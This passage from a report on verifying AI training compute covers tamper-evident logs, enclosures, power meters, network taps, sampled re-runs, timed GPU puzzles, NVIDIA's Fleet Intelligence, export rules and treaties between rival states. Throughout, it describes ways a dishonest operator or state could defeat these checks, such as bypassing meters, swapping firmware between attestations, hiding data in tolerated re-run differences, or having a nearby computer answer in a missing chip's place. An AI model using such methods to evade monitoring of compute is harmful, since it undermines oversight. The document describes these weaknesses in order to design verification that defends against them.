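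Repairs are the main practical difficulty. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training run for Llama 3, which had 466 interruptions in 54 days on 16,000 H100s. Meta attributed 78 per cent of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware problems. At the same rate per GPU, the 9,216-GPU cluster would have about five interruptions a day. Many would not require anyone to open a tray, but each one that did would break a seal. Either an inspector would have to be on call, or the operator would have to film the repair and wait for someone to replace the seal. Frequent repairs would also give a dishonest operator regular excuses to open machines.

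### Enclosures that respond to tampering

A tamper-responding enclosure has sensors in its walls, such as a fine conductive mesh, that detect a breach and trigger a response without an inspection. For a compute log, erasing the signing keys would probably be enough, because the device could no longer sign records and the verifier would notice that they had stopped arriving. Petrie and Aarne say that the harsher response, permanently disabling the chip, matters when a rule has to constrain future use, while tamper evidence is sufficient for verification.

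Such enclosures exist for small security devices. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four products with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for such devices. AI chips are much harder to enclose because a single B200 can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the wall without leaving a way in for tools. One option is to seal a whole rack, with spare chips inside so that it can keep working after a few failures. But a single breach would then expose every chip in the rack.

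False alarms would be expensive too. If each GPU's enclosure gave one false alarm every ten years, the 9,216-GPU cluster would have two or three a day, and each could interrupt a training run.

Petrie and Aarne's flexHEG design (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) puts both the AI chip and the guarantee processor inside the enclosure. The guarantee processor would measure the chip's activity, check it against a rule and sign the result, so the developer would not have to reveal its model or data. The processor could be much simpler than an AI chip, and its design could be public. If the parties distrust each other's factories, they could install three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and accept a result only if at least two agree.

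The choice of position affects how easily an operator could deceive it:

- It could replace the server's management module, which already has power readings and is fairly easy to swap. But the chip's working data does not pass through that module, so an attacker may find its readings easier to fake.
- It could sit on the data path, perhaps as a modified network card, where it would see everything that passes between the server and the wider cluster. This depends less on trusting the AI chip, but the processor has to keep up with the traffic.

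An early flexHEG prototype takes detailed power measurements but is far from the full system. Petrie and Aarne wanted to have flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027. They estimated that if manufacturers built it into new AI chips, those chips would take roughly four to eight years to replace older ones in frontier development. Retrofitting would be quicker. Neither approach would account for a chip that left the factory without a guarantee processor and was never added to the log.

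### An employee, a company and a state

A dishonest employee might run private jobs on the company's chips or take a bribe to hide a customer's training run. Tamper-evident logs work well against such an employee because the rest of the company has no reason to help with the deception. Someone who can edit the scheduler's records usually cannot also change the purchase ledger, the GPUs' readings and the checkpoints that outside witnesses hold. An employee with physical access could perhaps steal keys from a few servers, but hiding a run of 10^26 operations would require doing this for thousands of chips.

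A company can coordinate all those departments, but more people then know the secret. Petrie and Aarne expect a company to rely on a few trusted employees and to prefer methods with an innocent explanation, such as leaving a firmware flaw unpatched or reporting some chips as lost. They point to Volkswagen, where dozens of employees were involved in technical changes that let cars pass emissions tests. A conspiracy of that size is possible, but it gives a regulator many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programmes and staff interviews partly because these methods need little new technology. A company also has little control over what its suppliers tell a regulator.

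A state may control the customs service, the electricity company and the courts meant to protect whistleblowers, so it could forge many of the records that would expose a company. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures by assigning hundreds of specialists to the task, though at an unknown cost per chip. A state that helped design the enclosure might also build in a weakness. Against such an adversary, the most useful inventory records are those kept abroad by chip and memory manufacturers. Baker and colleagues would add intelligence gathering, and they expect that adversaries could get around checks built into or attached to the chips until there is much more research.

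A state might also stop caring about being caught, expel the inspectors, cut the network link and use every chip as it pleases. The verifier would still have the earlier checkpoints and would know when reporting stopped. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define refusal to cooperate as itself a violation, so the other parties could respond without first proving what the chips were doing.

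## Which independent measurements could check the records?

A false log can stay consistent if the operator controls all the equipment that produces its numbers, so the verifier needs an independent measurement to test it. The verifier could meter the site's electricity, copy its network traffic, repeat some of the declared work on other machines, or have the GPUs solve timed puzzles.

### Metering the electricity

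A verifier could put its own power meter on the cable that feeds each rack. The meter would not rely on the operator's firmware or the servers' own sensors, so neither a modified management controller nor a swapped resistor on a server board would change its reading. The operator could bypass the meter with a second cable, so an inspector would have to trace the wiring and check it again after any building work.

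Metered energy limits how much computation was possible:

most operations possible = energy used × operations per joule at the chip's most efficient setting

Suppose the GPUs in the earlier example can perform at most 4 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule. At 680 watts each, the 9,216 GPUs use about 9 gigawatt-hours in 60 days, or 3.2 × 10^13 joules, enough for at most 1.3 × 10^26 operations. Chip-hours and peak speed already gave a slightly lower ceiling of 1.2 × 10^26, so the meter doesn't improve the estimate for a busy cluster.

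The energy meter helps much more when the operator claims that the GPUs were idle. At 64 watts each, they would use about a tenth of the energy, and the limit would fall to 1.2 × 10^25 even if all of that energy had gone into arithmetic. If the log showed an idle cluster and the meter showed 9 gigawatt-hours, the log would be false.

Measurement error could hide smaller false reports. Suppose the meter's error and the uncertainty about fans, pumps and conversion losses come to 5 per cent of the GPUs' power. That is about 313 kilowatts, enough to keep roughly 510 supposedly idle GPUs busy. At peak speed, they could perform 6.6 × 10^24 operations in 60 days, which would push a declared run over a threshold of 10^26 only if it were already close.

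A verifier can't distinguish training from other heavy work with a power meter alone, so Baker and colleagues combine power meters with re-runs of the declared work. If the verifier knows how much energy the declared jobs should have used, it can check whether the meters recorded more. An operator could defeat this check by running its jobs efficiently, declaring that they ran inefficiently, and using the saved time for something else. To catch this, the verifier would need to know how efficiently each job could have run, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

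They also say that somebody still has to design or find suitable sensors, and they count manufacturing and installation among the drawbacks. Ordinary electricity meters are cheap compared with AI racks, so securing them would probably cost more than buying them. The experiments with external current probes described earlier each covered only one GPU, a much smaller scale than a metered data centre.

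### Tapping the network

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. On optical fibre, the simplest tap is a splitter made of fused glass, which sends part of the light down a second fibre and contains no electronics to hack. A tap on the cables leaving the building records external traffic, such as customers' questions and the model's replies. Taps inside the building can record what the GPUs send to each other and to storage.

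Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a gateway for external traffic. The verifier receives only hashes, and the operator keeps the data in case the verifier asks for it. The difficulty is that each side suspects the other's hardware of sending secret messages, so the design lets each side watch the other's devices:

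1. Each side's device commits to a random number and then reveals it. The gateway combines the two numbers, so neither side controls the result.
2. The gateway writes the combined numbers into the parts of each packet's header that a sender could otherwise choose freely. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule. These steps remove messages hidden in the headers or the timing.
3. A processor that the verifier trusts hashes the contents of the packets.
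4. A splitter gives the operator a copy of everything that this processor sends out. The operator recalculates the hashes to confirm that nothing else is leaving.

The design assumes that guards and inspections have closed every other route out of the building, including radio and power-line signals. It also focuses on sites that handle customers' requests.

The team has not built the gateway, so its results come from estimates and a simulation. The simulation, written in Python, handled about 39 megabits a second. The team estimates that a site with 100,000 GPUs would send out about 40 gigabytes a second, roughly 8,000 times as much. Hardware could narrow this gap, since other researchers have built header-cleaning devices that run at 100 gigabits a second, and a mid-range programmable chip could do the hashing. Storing a year of traffic from such a site would take 1,260 petabytes, or about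 €22.5 million of hard drives. The team puts this below 1 per cent of the site's cost and considers the figure very pessimistic, since it assumes a separate message for every token.

The volume of traffic might be the most useful measurement for compute accounting. The hardest entry to check in the earlier registry was 7 million chip-hours spent serving customers. The team assumes that each GPU produces 2,000 tokens a second at 200 bytes per token, so those hours should have produced about 10 petabytes of replies. If the tap recorded only one petabyte, either the service was very inefficient or the GPUs spent most of those hours on something else. An operator could send meaningless replies to make up the volume, but the verifier might ask to see them.

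The tap would also make it harder to split a training run between sites, because the operator would have to show the verifier the contents of any transfer the verifier picked.

Some data could still leak out. Re-running a model does not always reproduce its replies exactly, so the check has to allow small differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could use this allowance to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. In the worst case, with every GPU serving customers at full capacity, a site with 200,000 GPUs could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. At the same rate per GPU, the 9,216-GPU cluster could leak 1.8 megabits a second and send out the 800-gigabyte example model in about 40 days. That is fast enough to steal the finished model, but far too slow to split a training run between sites.

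The gateway's biggest weakness for checking a compute threshold is that it targets results leaving the building. A developer who trains past the threshold has broken it even if the model stays inside, so the verifier needs taps on the internal network to observe the training.

Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, compares the costs. The estimates are shares of the data centre's cost:

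| Where the tap goes | What it could reveal | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cables leaving the site | Requests, replies and transfers between sites | About 0.01% |
| Storage network | Which models and data the GPUs load, and when they save checkpoints | 0.3–0.5% |
| Optical links between GPUs | The exchanges that large training runs depend on | 0.2–1.5% |

The first figure allows for 100 times as much traffic as customers' replies would produce. It comes to $885,000 of equipment for a data centre that cost about $9.3 billion. The storage tap looks especially useful for checking job records, because there is little reason for a job labelled "customer service" to save a new checkpoint every hour.

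Passive optical taps cannot read copper cables, which carry most of the traffic inside an NVL72 rack. Cankaya expects a copper tap to need help from the companies that make the switches or signal-boosting chips, and at least a year of preparation before manufacturing. This limitation is tolerable for a threshold of 10^26 operations, because a single NVL72 rack is too small for a training run of that size and would have to exchange data with other racks. It is a serious problem for Google's TPU pods, which can hold more than 9,000 chips. An entire frontier training run could take place inside one pod without sending data through a tap between pods.

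Financial regulators already depend on similar equipment. The German stock exchange, where some traders have a strong incentive to hide their activity, uses dozens of programmable taps to record and timestamp trades. Engineers still need to find out whether the fastest links in AI data centres would work reliably after a tap diverts some of their light.

### Repeating a sample of the work

Shavit's 2023 proposal relied on re-running parts of declared training runs. The verifier doesn't have to repeat much of the work to catch widespread lying. If a fraction *p* of the segments are false and the verifier checks *n* segments at random, then:

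chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With 1 per cent of segments false, each check has a 99 per cent chance of landing on an honest one. The chance that 300 checks all do so is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, so the verifier has a 95 per cent chance of catching a false segment. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the odds for other sample sizes:

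| Random checks | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

The number of checks does not depend on the size of the data centre. The formula assumes that checking a false segment always exposes it, and that the operator commits to its records before the verifier chooses the sample.

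The compute needed for re-running depends on the size of a segment. Customer requests are small and independent, so repeating 300 of them takes little compute. A training run is one long calculation, and the verifier can start only from a saved checkpoint. If the developer saves one every hour, a 60-day run has 1,440 segments, and re-running 300 of them would repeat about a fifth of the run.

Inspectors would need fewer checks to find a large violation. A hidden run of 10^25 operations would use at least 8.4 per cent of the 9,216-GPU cluster's 16-bit capacity over 60 days. If it replaced declared work in that share of the segments, 35 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Those checks would mean repeating 35 hours of the whole cluster's work, which would take eight NVL72 racks about 23 days and would be expensive but plausible for an annual inspection.

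A successful re-run shows that the declared work gives the declared result, but it doesn't rule out other work running at the same time. An operator could train a second model in the spare capacity of every segment and still pass every check. This is another reason to compare the re-runs with power readings. If the declared work should take 40 minutes and the GPUs were busy for an hour, the operator would have to explain the extra 20 minutes. Baker and colleagues also warn that an operator might design code or data to fool partial re-runs, and say researchers still need to develop tests for this.

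#### Why an honest re-run might not match

Computers round numbers in floating-point arithmetic, so the order of additions can affect the result. With three significant figures, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost to rounding. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. A GPU may add numbers in a different order depending on the GPU model, its software and how many requests it handles together. An honest operator's re-run could therefore produce slightly different numbers, and eventually a different word in a reply.

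A verifier could accept small differences, but an operator could use that tolerance to smuggle out data. Cankaya prefers to reproduce the calculation exactly. The operator would record the hardware model, the exact model weights, how the work was divided between chips, the software versions and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). During inference, only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so most of this record would be short.

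Cankaya has built an emulator that reproduces the rounding for Qwen3 4B, a small language model, without the same hardware. It is a proof of concept and still inefficient. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published software that gives the same result whatever the batch size, which Cankaya and colleagues cite as evidence that exact reproduction can work on a commercial scale. These examples mainly concern inference. In training, a tiny difference feeds into every later step, so the verifier would want exact reproduction even more.

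#### Proof without a second computer

A zero-knowledge proof would let the developer prove that it did a calculation correctly without showing the verifier the private data. The method is slow. In an experiment Cankaya cites, one A100 GPU took 803 seconds to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens.

Checking only a sample of requests reduces the computation needed. Cankaya estimates that 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 such proofs a day. If none of them failed, a verifier could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of that day's requests to a fleet of 200,000 GPUs broke the rules. The estimate covers inference on a fairly small model. If the trend in the experiment continued, a model 100 times larger would need about ten times as many GPUs for the same number of proofs.

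### Setting the GPUs timed puzzles

A busy GPU takes longer to solve a puzzle than an idle one. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, tested whether this could reveal activity when neither the server nor the GPU's firmware is trustworthy. They used four kinds of puzzle on NVIDIA's T4 and H100 GPUs:

- **Hash search.** The GPU tries inputs until it finds one whose hash is below a target. This uses many of its processing units at once, but solving times vary a lot because luck plays a part.
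- **Repeated squaring.** Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra processors cannot speed up a single chain. The times are much more predictable.
- **Matrix multiplication.** This occupies the GPU's tensor cores.
- **Memory test.** The GPU has to keep a large block of random data in its own fast memory and hash it on request.

The first three tests took longer when a language model was running on the same GPU, and larger models generally caused longer delays. The memory test gave the clearest result. The team put 60 gigabytes of random data on an H100 and sent it a fresh random number, which the GPU had to combine with the data to calculate its answer. When the data was in the server's ordinary memory instead, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer, a delay large enough to measure over a network. When the team loaded a model with 72 billion parameters, the GPU did not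 have room for both, so some of the test data moved to the slower memory, and the team could tell from the delay.

This test could contradict a log that lists GPUs as idle, because a GPU holding 60 gigabytes of the verifier's data has little room to train a large model. The earlier registry listed 1.27 million chip-hours as "idle or under repair". The test could also expose an ordinary computer that signs entries with a missing GPU's key, because the computer could not answer the puzzle in time.

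The overhead depends on what the GPU is supposed to be doing. The first three puzzles run continuously, so they use extra power and slow down the customer's work. The memory test barely affects power or speed because it runs only occasionally, at random times, but it occupies most of the GPU's memory, so it would suit idle chips much better than working ones.

Monfared and colleagues did not measure how often their tests would flag an honest operator or miss a dishonest one, and they left the choice of thresholds to later work. Another GPU of the same model could also answer in place of the one being tested. Challenging every GPU at the same time should help, because each one can hold only one full set of the data, but the team did not test this on a large cluster.

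Cankaya suggests going further by filling all of a machine's memory and storage with random data, which would erase any hidden job. Cankaya estimates this would take tens of minutes for the memory in a group of servers and hours for their solid-state drives, so an operator would accept it only occasionally.

Timing measurements can also check the inventory. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) measured how long different parts of a GPU took to reach different regions of its memory. The pattern of delays stayed stable during a six-hour test at full load. Among five rented GPUs, they could distinguish a V100, an H200 and a B200 by their patterns. Signal delays to 168 places on the internet also put the B200 within 44 kilometres of its claimed location.

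An inventory that listed a V100 as a B200 would fail this check. But Alpay and Alpay did not compare two GPUs of the same model, so they did not show that the check could detect a swap in a rack of 72 identical chips. An operator can also refuse to run the check.

### A rival design that trusts guards more than chips

Cankaya's working paper combines several of these checks into a system for rival states. It assumes that two such states will never agree to trust the same complex chip, because neither can prove that a chip has no hidden fault. The design therefore relies on physical security, simple optical parts that both sides can inspect, and separate computers for each side:

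1. Guards, cameras and radio sensors isolate a group of AI servers, so that the only links to the outside are cables with taps.
2. The taps send hashes of the traffic to the verifier. The operator keeps the data on site.
3. The verifier picks some hashes, and the operator loads the matching data into an isolated audit room in the same building.
4. At least three sets of computers in the room re-run the work. The operator trusts one, the verifier trusts another and a third party supplies the last.
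5. If the computers agree, a short result leaves the room through equipment that removes hidden signals. If they disagree, nothing leaves and the two sides investigate.

Confidential data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form. Nuclear warhead inspectors have used a similar arrangement, in which a sealed device examines secret measurements and shows the inspectors only a pass or a fail.

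The audit room still needs fast GPUs, which neither side may trust. Cankaya proposes giving a GPU the inputs but not the operator's claimed answer. A small, simple device then compares the GPU's answer with the claim. A corrupted GPU could give a wrong answer, but it would lack the information needed to match a false claim.

The table compares this design with a log built from management records. The entries on the cost and speed of logs are inferences from how operators already use the equipment.

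| | Management logs | Low-trust design |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Probably low, because operators already collect most of the data | Should be below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1% |
| Speed of deployment | Probably months for existing readings, but years for new chips that sign them | Should take weeks or months |
| Main assumptions | The firmware and sensors give true readings, and job labels are honest | No untapped link leaves the building, and each side can trust its own simple devices |
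| What it can check | Inventory, chip-hours, power and job records | The content of individual calculations |
| Testing | Operators use the parts daily, but not against themselves | Other industries use many of the parts, but the whole system is still a draft |

The cost and speed figures for the low-trust design are requirements that Cankaya set. The deployment target looks optimistic, because someone would first have to finish designing the gateway, test it against skilled attackers, install it without giving either side a chance to tamper with it, and build a guarded audit room. Cankaya lists even the room's power supply as an open question.

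Training is harder to check this way than inference. For inference, Cankaya suggests isolating groups of a few hundred chips. A large training run may need one secure boundary around the whole cluster, or taps that can handle the much heavier traffic between groups. The design also does not cover secret data centres, so it needs the same chip tracking and searches as a management log.

Cankaya would probably object to the comparison, having argued in the working paper that total training compute reveals too little about what a developer is doing. Cankaya wants to check rules such as a ban on using unapproved models, which requires evidence about individual calculations. A verifier who only enforces a compute threshold needs less detail and could start with evidence that is easier to collect.

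### How logs could help the other checks

In the simplest version of Cankaya's design, the verifier has a long list of hashes but doesn't know which belong to a training run. The operator can label them, for example as replies to customers. A tamper-evident job log could provide those labels and fix them at the time of the work, before the operator knows which hashes the verifier will choose.

Logs could also supply much of the information needed for an exact re-run. The inventory gives the hardware model, and job records show which chips worked together. The operator would have to add the software versions and batch sizes, which ordinary scheduling records may leave out.

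Knowing which segments to inspect would reduce the number of checks the most. If 1 per cent of the segments are false, a random search needs 300 checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. If warning signs in the logs narrow the search to a tenth of the segments, and all the false ones are in that tenth, 30 checks are enough. Such signs might include a rack labelled idle with a meter reading of 50 kilowatts, or a customer-service job that keeps saving checkpoints.

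The operator writes the log, however, and could use it to draw attention away from a hidden run. A verifier should therefore choose most of its sample at random. Out of 300 checks, for example, it could use 100 on suspicious entries and 200 on randomly chosen segments. If 1 per cent of segments had false records, the 200 random checks would still have an 87 per cent chance of catching at least one.

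Logs could also help explain honest failures. A re-run might fail to match because the operator lied, a memory error changed one bit, or the audit software has a fault. Cankaya warns that an agreement could collapse if the verifier treats every mismatch as cheating, while a verifier that accepts every technical excuse could let a cheat go undetected. If the hardware log recorded a memory error on the GPU during the original run, and an outside witness held a checkpoint covering that entry before the check, the operator could not have invented the excuse after the check failed.

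## For which rules would such records be good enough?

The evidence needed for a rule depends on who might gain from a false record and how much harm a wrong conclusion would do. A log that satisfies a company's own auditor could be nearly useless to a rival government. The table compares four uses, with entries inferred from the strengths and weaknesses of the records described so far.

| Use | Likely deceiver | Records that would probably be enough | Who would hold them | Error the rule could tolerate |
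|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own assurance | An employee or a customer, though honest mistakes are more likely | Job records and chip readings, with regular checkpoints | The company, with checkpoints at its auditor | About 30 per cent, if the company stays well below the threshold |
| Domestic reporting and audit | The developer, perhaps with help from its cloud company | The same, plus cloud bills, chip purchase records and occasional site visits | The operator keeps the entries; the regulator or an audit firm holds the checkpoints | Less than the gap between the largest declared run and the threshold |
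| Export-licence conditions | A buyer, a reseller or a tenant hiding its real owner | Chip identities and locations, and chip-hours for each customer | The operator and the chipmaker, with access for export officials | Hundreds of kilometres in location, but few missing chips |
| An agreement between rival states | A government that controls the operator | All of the above, plus independent meters, re-runs and inspections | The operator keeps the data on site; a joint body and outside witnesses hold the checkpoints | Whatever both governments decide they can live with |

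### A company checking its own total

A developer needs to know its own training compute total before anyone else asks for it, because crossing a threshold brings legal duties. Its managers have little reason to falsify a figure for their own use, so a wrong total is more likely to come from a run that restarted under a new job number or a record that lists the wrong GPU model. Ordinary job records and DCGM readings should catch most of these mistakes, and a hash chain would reveal any later edits by an employee.

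If the true total could be up to 30 per cent above the estimate, the company can be confident of staying below 10^26 operations as long as its estimate is below about 7.7 × 10^25. Above that figure, it needs better readings or should assume it has crossed the threshold.

The same records are less convincing to customers or investors, because the company decided what to log. An audit firm that received log checkpoints from the start of the run could at least confirm that nobody later rewrote the log to change the total.

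### Reporting to a domestic regulator

A domestic regulator has to allow for a dishonest developer, but it may have legal powers that make up for weaknesses in the log. With the right powers, it could order the cloud company, chip seller and electricity supplier to hand over their own records, and fine a developer that lied. The log would then only have to commit the developer to a detailed account that the regulator could check against other evidence, rather than prove the total training compute by itself.

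The regulator can start by adding the highest plausible total for the largest declared run to the most computation that the unexplained chip-hours could have produced. For example, a declared run might be estimated at 8 × 10^25 operations, and the unexplained chip-hours could have produced up to 5 × 10^24 more. If the estimate for the run could be 10 per cent too low, the sum is 9.3 × 10^25, and the regulator can accept a claim to be below 10^26. If it could be 30 per cent too low, the sum is 1.09 × 10^26, and the regulator should ask for more detail about that run before accusing anyone.

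Current law gives regulators only part of what they would need. Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission request documents and information from a provider, and Article 92 lets it evaluate a model. The Commission could presumably request the data behind a compute estimate, but its guidelines don't require providers to keep that data in tamper-evident form. California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require an outside audit of their training compute. The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force.

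Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* describes a November 2026 draft of the FRONTIER Act, which would set a federal minimum for AI safeguards and generally let states enforce laws that are at least as protective. If Congress passed that version, a state could probably still require developers to keep verifiable compute records.

### Export licences and NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

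The United States requires licences for exports of advanced AI chips to some countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, enforces these rules. One of its main concerns is that a buyer will resell the chips or move them to China. To check for this, BIS needs to know which chips a company has and roughly where they are, but not how many operations they performed.

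Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service from NVIDIA, is the closest system now in use. NVIDIA offers it free to owners, operators and tenants of its data-centre GPUs, and describes it in a technical post:

1. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each GPU server. The agent runs on the server's operating system. It can read data but not change settings, and NVIDIA has published its source code.
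2. The agent collects readings from DCGM and a similar tool, covering the server, its GPUs, NVLink and the network. It sends them to NVIDIA's cloud service.
3. Once a day, or on request, the agent obtains signed firmware measurements from each GPU. An NVIDIA service compares them with reference manifests and returns a pass or a fail.
4. The operator sees the results on a dashboard, grouped by site, and can download reports.

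Attestation works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The service also monitors older Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, but doesn't attest them.

The service can also estimate where a GPU is. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* says NVIDIA's software does this from telemetry and network delays. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server sends a message and gets a reply 5 milliseconds later, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. Hainan, China's southernmost large island, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a round trip would take about 20 milliseconds. If a server in Singapore received a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip could not be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland.

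An operator can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. But the operator could have a nearby computer answer in the chip's place. To prevent this, the chip should have to sign each reply with a key stored inside it. Each millisecond spent signing adds 100 kilometres to the possible distance. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers for such tests would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

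### From an optional service to a requirement

NVIDIA initially described the service as optional and managed by the customer. Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that a smuggler could decline to take part. NVIDIA later made enrolment a condition of official partner status for cloud companies in Southeast Asia, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg.

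On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. According to NVIDIA's press release, quoted in Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, the tool lets customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits" and currently covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. NVIDIA will also continue to check some chips in person after delivery.

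That coverage is only about half a per cent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted, although Epoch's total includes chips from other companies. The requirement should raise the number, but TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that NVIDIA gave no timetable and did not explain how it would verify locations during audits. It is therefore unclear whether a nearby computer could respond in place of a missing chip. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* adds that NVIDIA has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties it will impose.

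Even with full coverage, Fleet Intelligence would not give a regulator a total for training compute. NVIDIA designed the service to work with any scheduler, and its technical post does not mention job records. A separate NVIDIA product, Base Command, handles job scheduling. Fleet Intelligence could show that 9,216 GPUs were busy for 60 days, but not whether they were used to train one model, train twenty or answer customers' questions.

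A dishonest operator could also easily falsify the readings. The agent runs on a server that the operator or its tenant controls, and it gets its utilisation figures through a driver that NVIDIA's attestation does not check. Anyone can read the agent's source code, but that doesn't show that a particular customer is running the published version. With daily attestation, the operator would have time to swap the firmware between checks.

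The inventory is the most useful part for compute accounting, especially for newer GPUs that can sign their measurements. A complete inventory might be enough to clear a small site, but clearing a large site would also require job records.

### The Chip Security Act

As introduced in the Senate in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would require companies to add location verification to export-controlled chips within six months of enactment, and exporters to tell BIS if a chip had been diverted or tampered with, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Cotton Introduces Bill to Safeguard Advanced AI Chips*. It would also require the Commerce and Defense departments to study other security mechanisms and mandate them if appropriate, which might eventually make compute logs a legal requirement.

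The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* reports that a House committee approved its version of the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. Citing people who described private negotiations, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last senator whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to include the bill in the annual defence bill. Congress still has to pass the final package. According to Eastland, the current version would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Neither would record how the chips were used.

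### Who is using the exported chips?

A developer can use chips abroad without owning them. A Chinese company could rent 10,000 GPUs in Malaysia, of the type in the earlier example, and perform 10^26 operations in about four months at 40 per cent utilisation, and every chip would pass its location check.

A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses this kind of rental. Kasanmascheff says the rule requires licences for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply "significant computing power" to companies headquartered in countries including China. An operator may also need a licence before it starts using chips it already has to supply such a company.

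NVIDIA has warned neoclouds to limit Chinese clients to 49 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. If that means a share of capacity, a neocloud would need chip-hours by customer to show that it had complied. A compute log would be more useful for this rule than for location checks, because it would show how many chips each customer used and for how long.

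A log that records chip-hours accurately but names a shell company as the customer would still mislead BIS, so the operator has to find out who owns its customers. A law firm's guide on Mondaq, written before the November rule, advises data-centre operators to know which GPUs they host, who owns and uses them, and for what purpose. The guide also describes civil penalties that give honest operators a strong reason to keep good records. These can reach about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and an operator can usually be liable without having known about the violation.

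### An agreement between rival states

An article in War on the Rocks describes a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China would each declare any training run above a set size before it starts and allow it to be monitored. Neither would have to limit its training, but both would have less reason to fear a surprise. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters would keep tamper-evident records. A joint secretariat would compare reports from those records with chip inventories and other monitoring, and ask for access if the evidence suggested a violation.

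Such an agreement would need more frequent reporting than a domestic rule. At 40 per cent utilisation, the 9,216-GPU cluster takes about 12 days to perform 10^25 operations. If the agreement set its limit at 10^25 operations, a quarterly check could come more than two months after an undeclared run had crossed it. The secretariat would probably need totals every week.

Ansari argues that verification hardware should be tamper-evident, a standard similar to the one the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses for nuclear material. The IAEA compares each country's accounts of its nuclear material with inspections, remote surveillance and satellite images. In Ansari's view, a state with a specialised laboratory could probably defeat the protection on a single chip, but doing this to thousands would be impractical and would leave evidence. The verifier therefore needs only a good chance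 of finding that evidence, even if individual chips can be broken.

This standard seems sensible for a compute log, because a large hidden run needs many chips. It offers less protection against a weakness added at the factory, which could affect every chip at once. Ansari considers such a weakness the more serious threat from a state.

Gaps are more serious in a compute log than in a nuclear inventory. An inspector who doubts a March entry about uranium may be able to weigh the material in June, but nobody can go back and measure the operations a GPU performed in March. Although re-running saved work can confirm what the operator declared, for undeclared work the verifier depends on records and measurements made at the time.

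Ansari also cites a proposal by Brundage and colleagues for four levels of assurance in AI auditing. The highest includes inspections at short notice, hardware attestation, destructive testing of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception. Brundage and colleagues say this level is not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and a treaty between rivals would probably need something close to it.

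No calculation can settle how much remaining doubt the two governments should accept. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but War on the Rocks describes both numbers as political judgements. The countries also disagreed about other matters, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

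A log also cannot make two countries want an agreement. If the leading country expects a short lead to give it a lasting advantage, it has little reason to warn its rival about its training runs. War on the Rocks assumes that both sides would value warning and does not claim to show it.

### Better evidence can reveal more secrets

War on the Rocks mainly argues that improving verification can make an agreement harder to reach. To confirm that a run stayed below a limit, inspectors might need to know how many chips a site has, how they connect, how busy they are and what they are running. The same information could reveal how quickly a country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which buildings support military work.

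The problem is worst when permitted and forbidden activities share equipment. Missile silos are large and serve one purpose, so another country can monitor them from a distance. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and inspectors who check it may learn industrial secrets. An AI cluster is as easy to spot as a silo, but like a fermenter, it has many uses.

Several methods described earlier would reduce the exposure. The operator can keep its data on site, send out only hashes and open selected entries. War on the Rocks goes further and calls for letting the inspected country check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. A secretariat could also publish only a yes or a no for each site every quarter, but a government that sees only the answer has to trust whoever examined the records.

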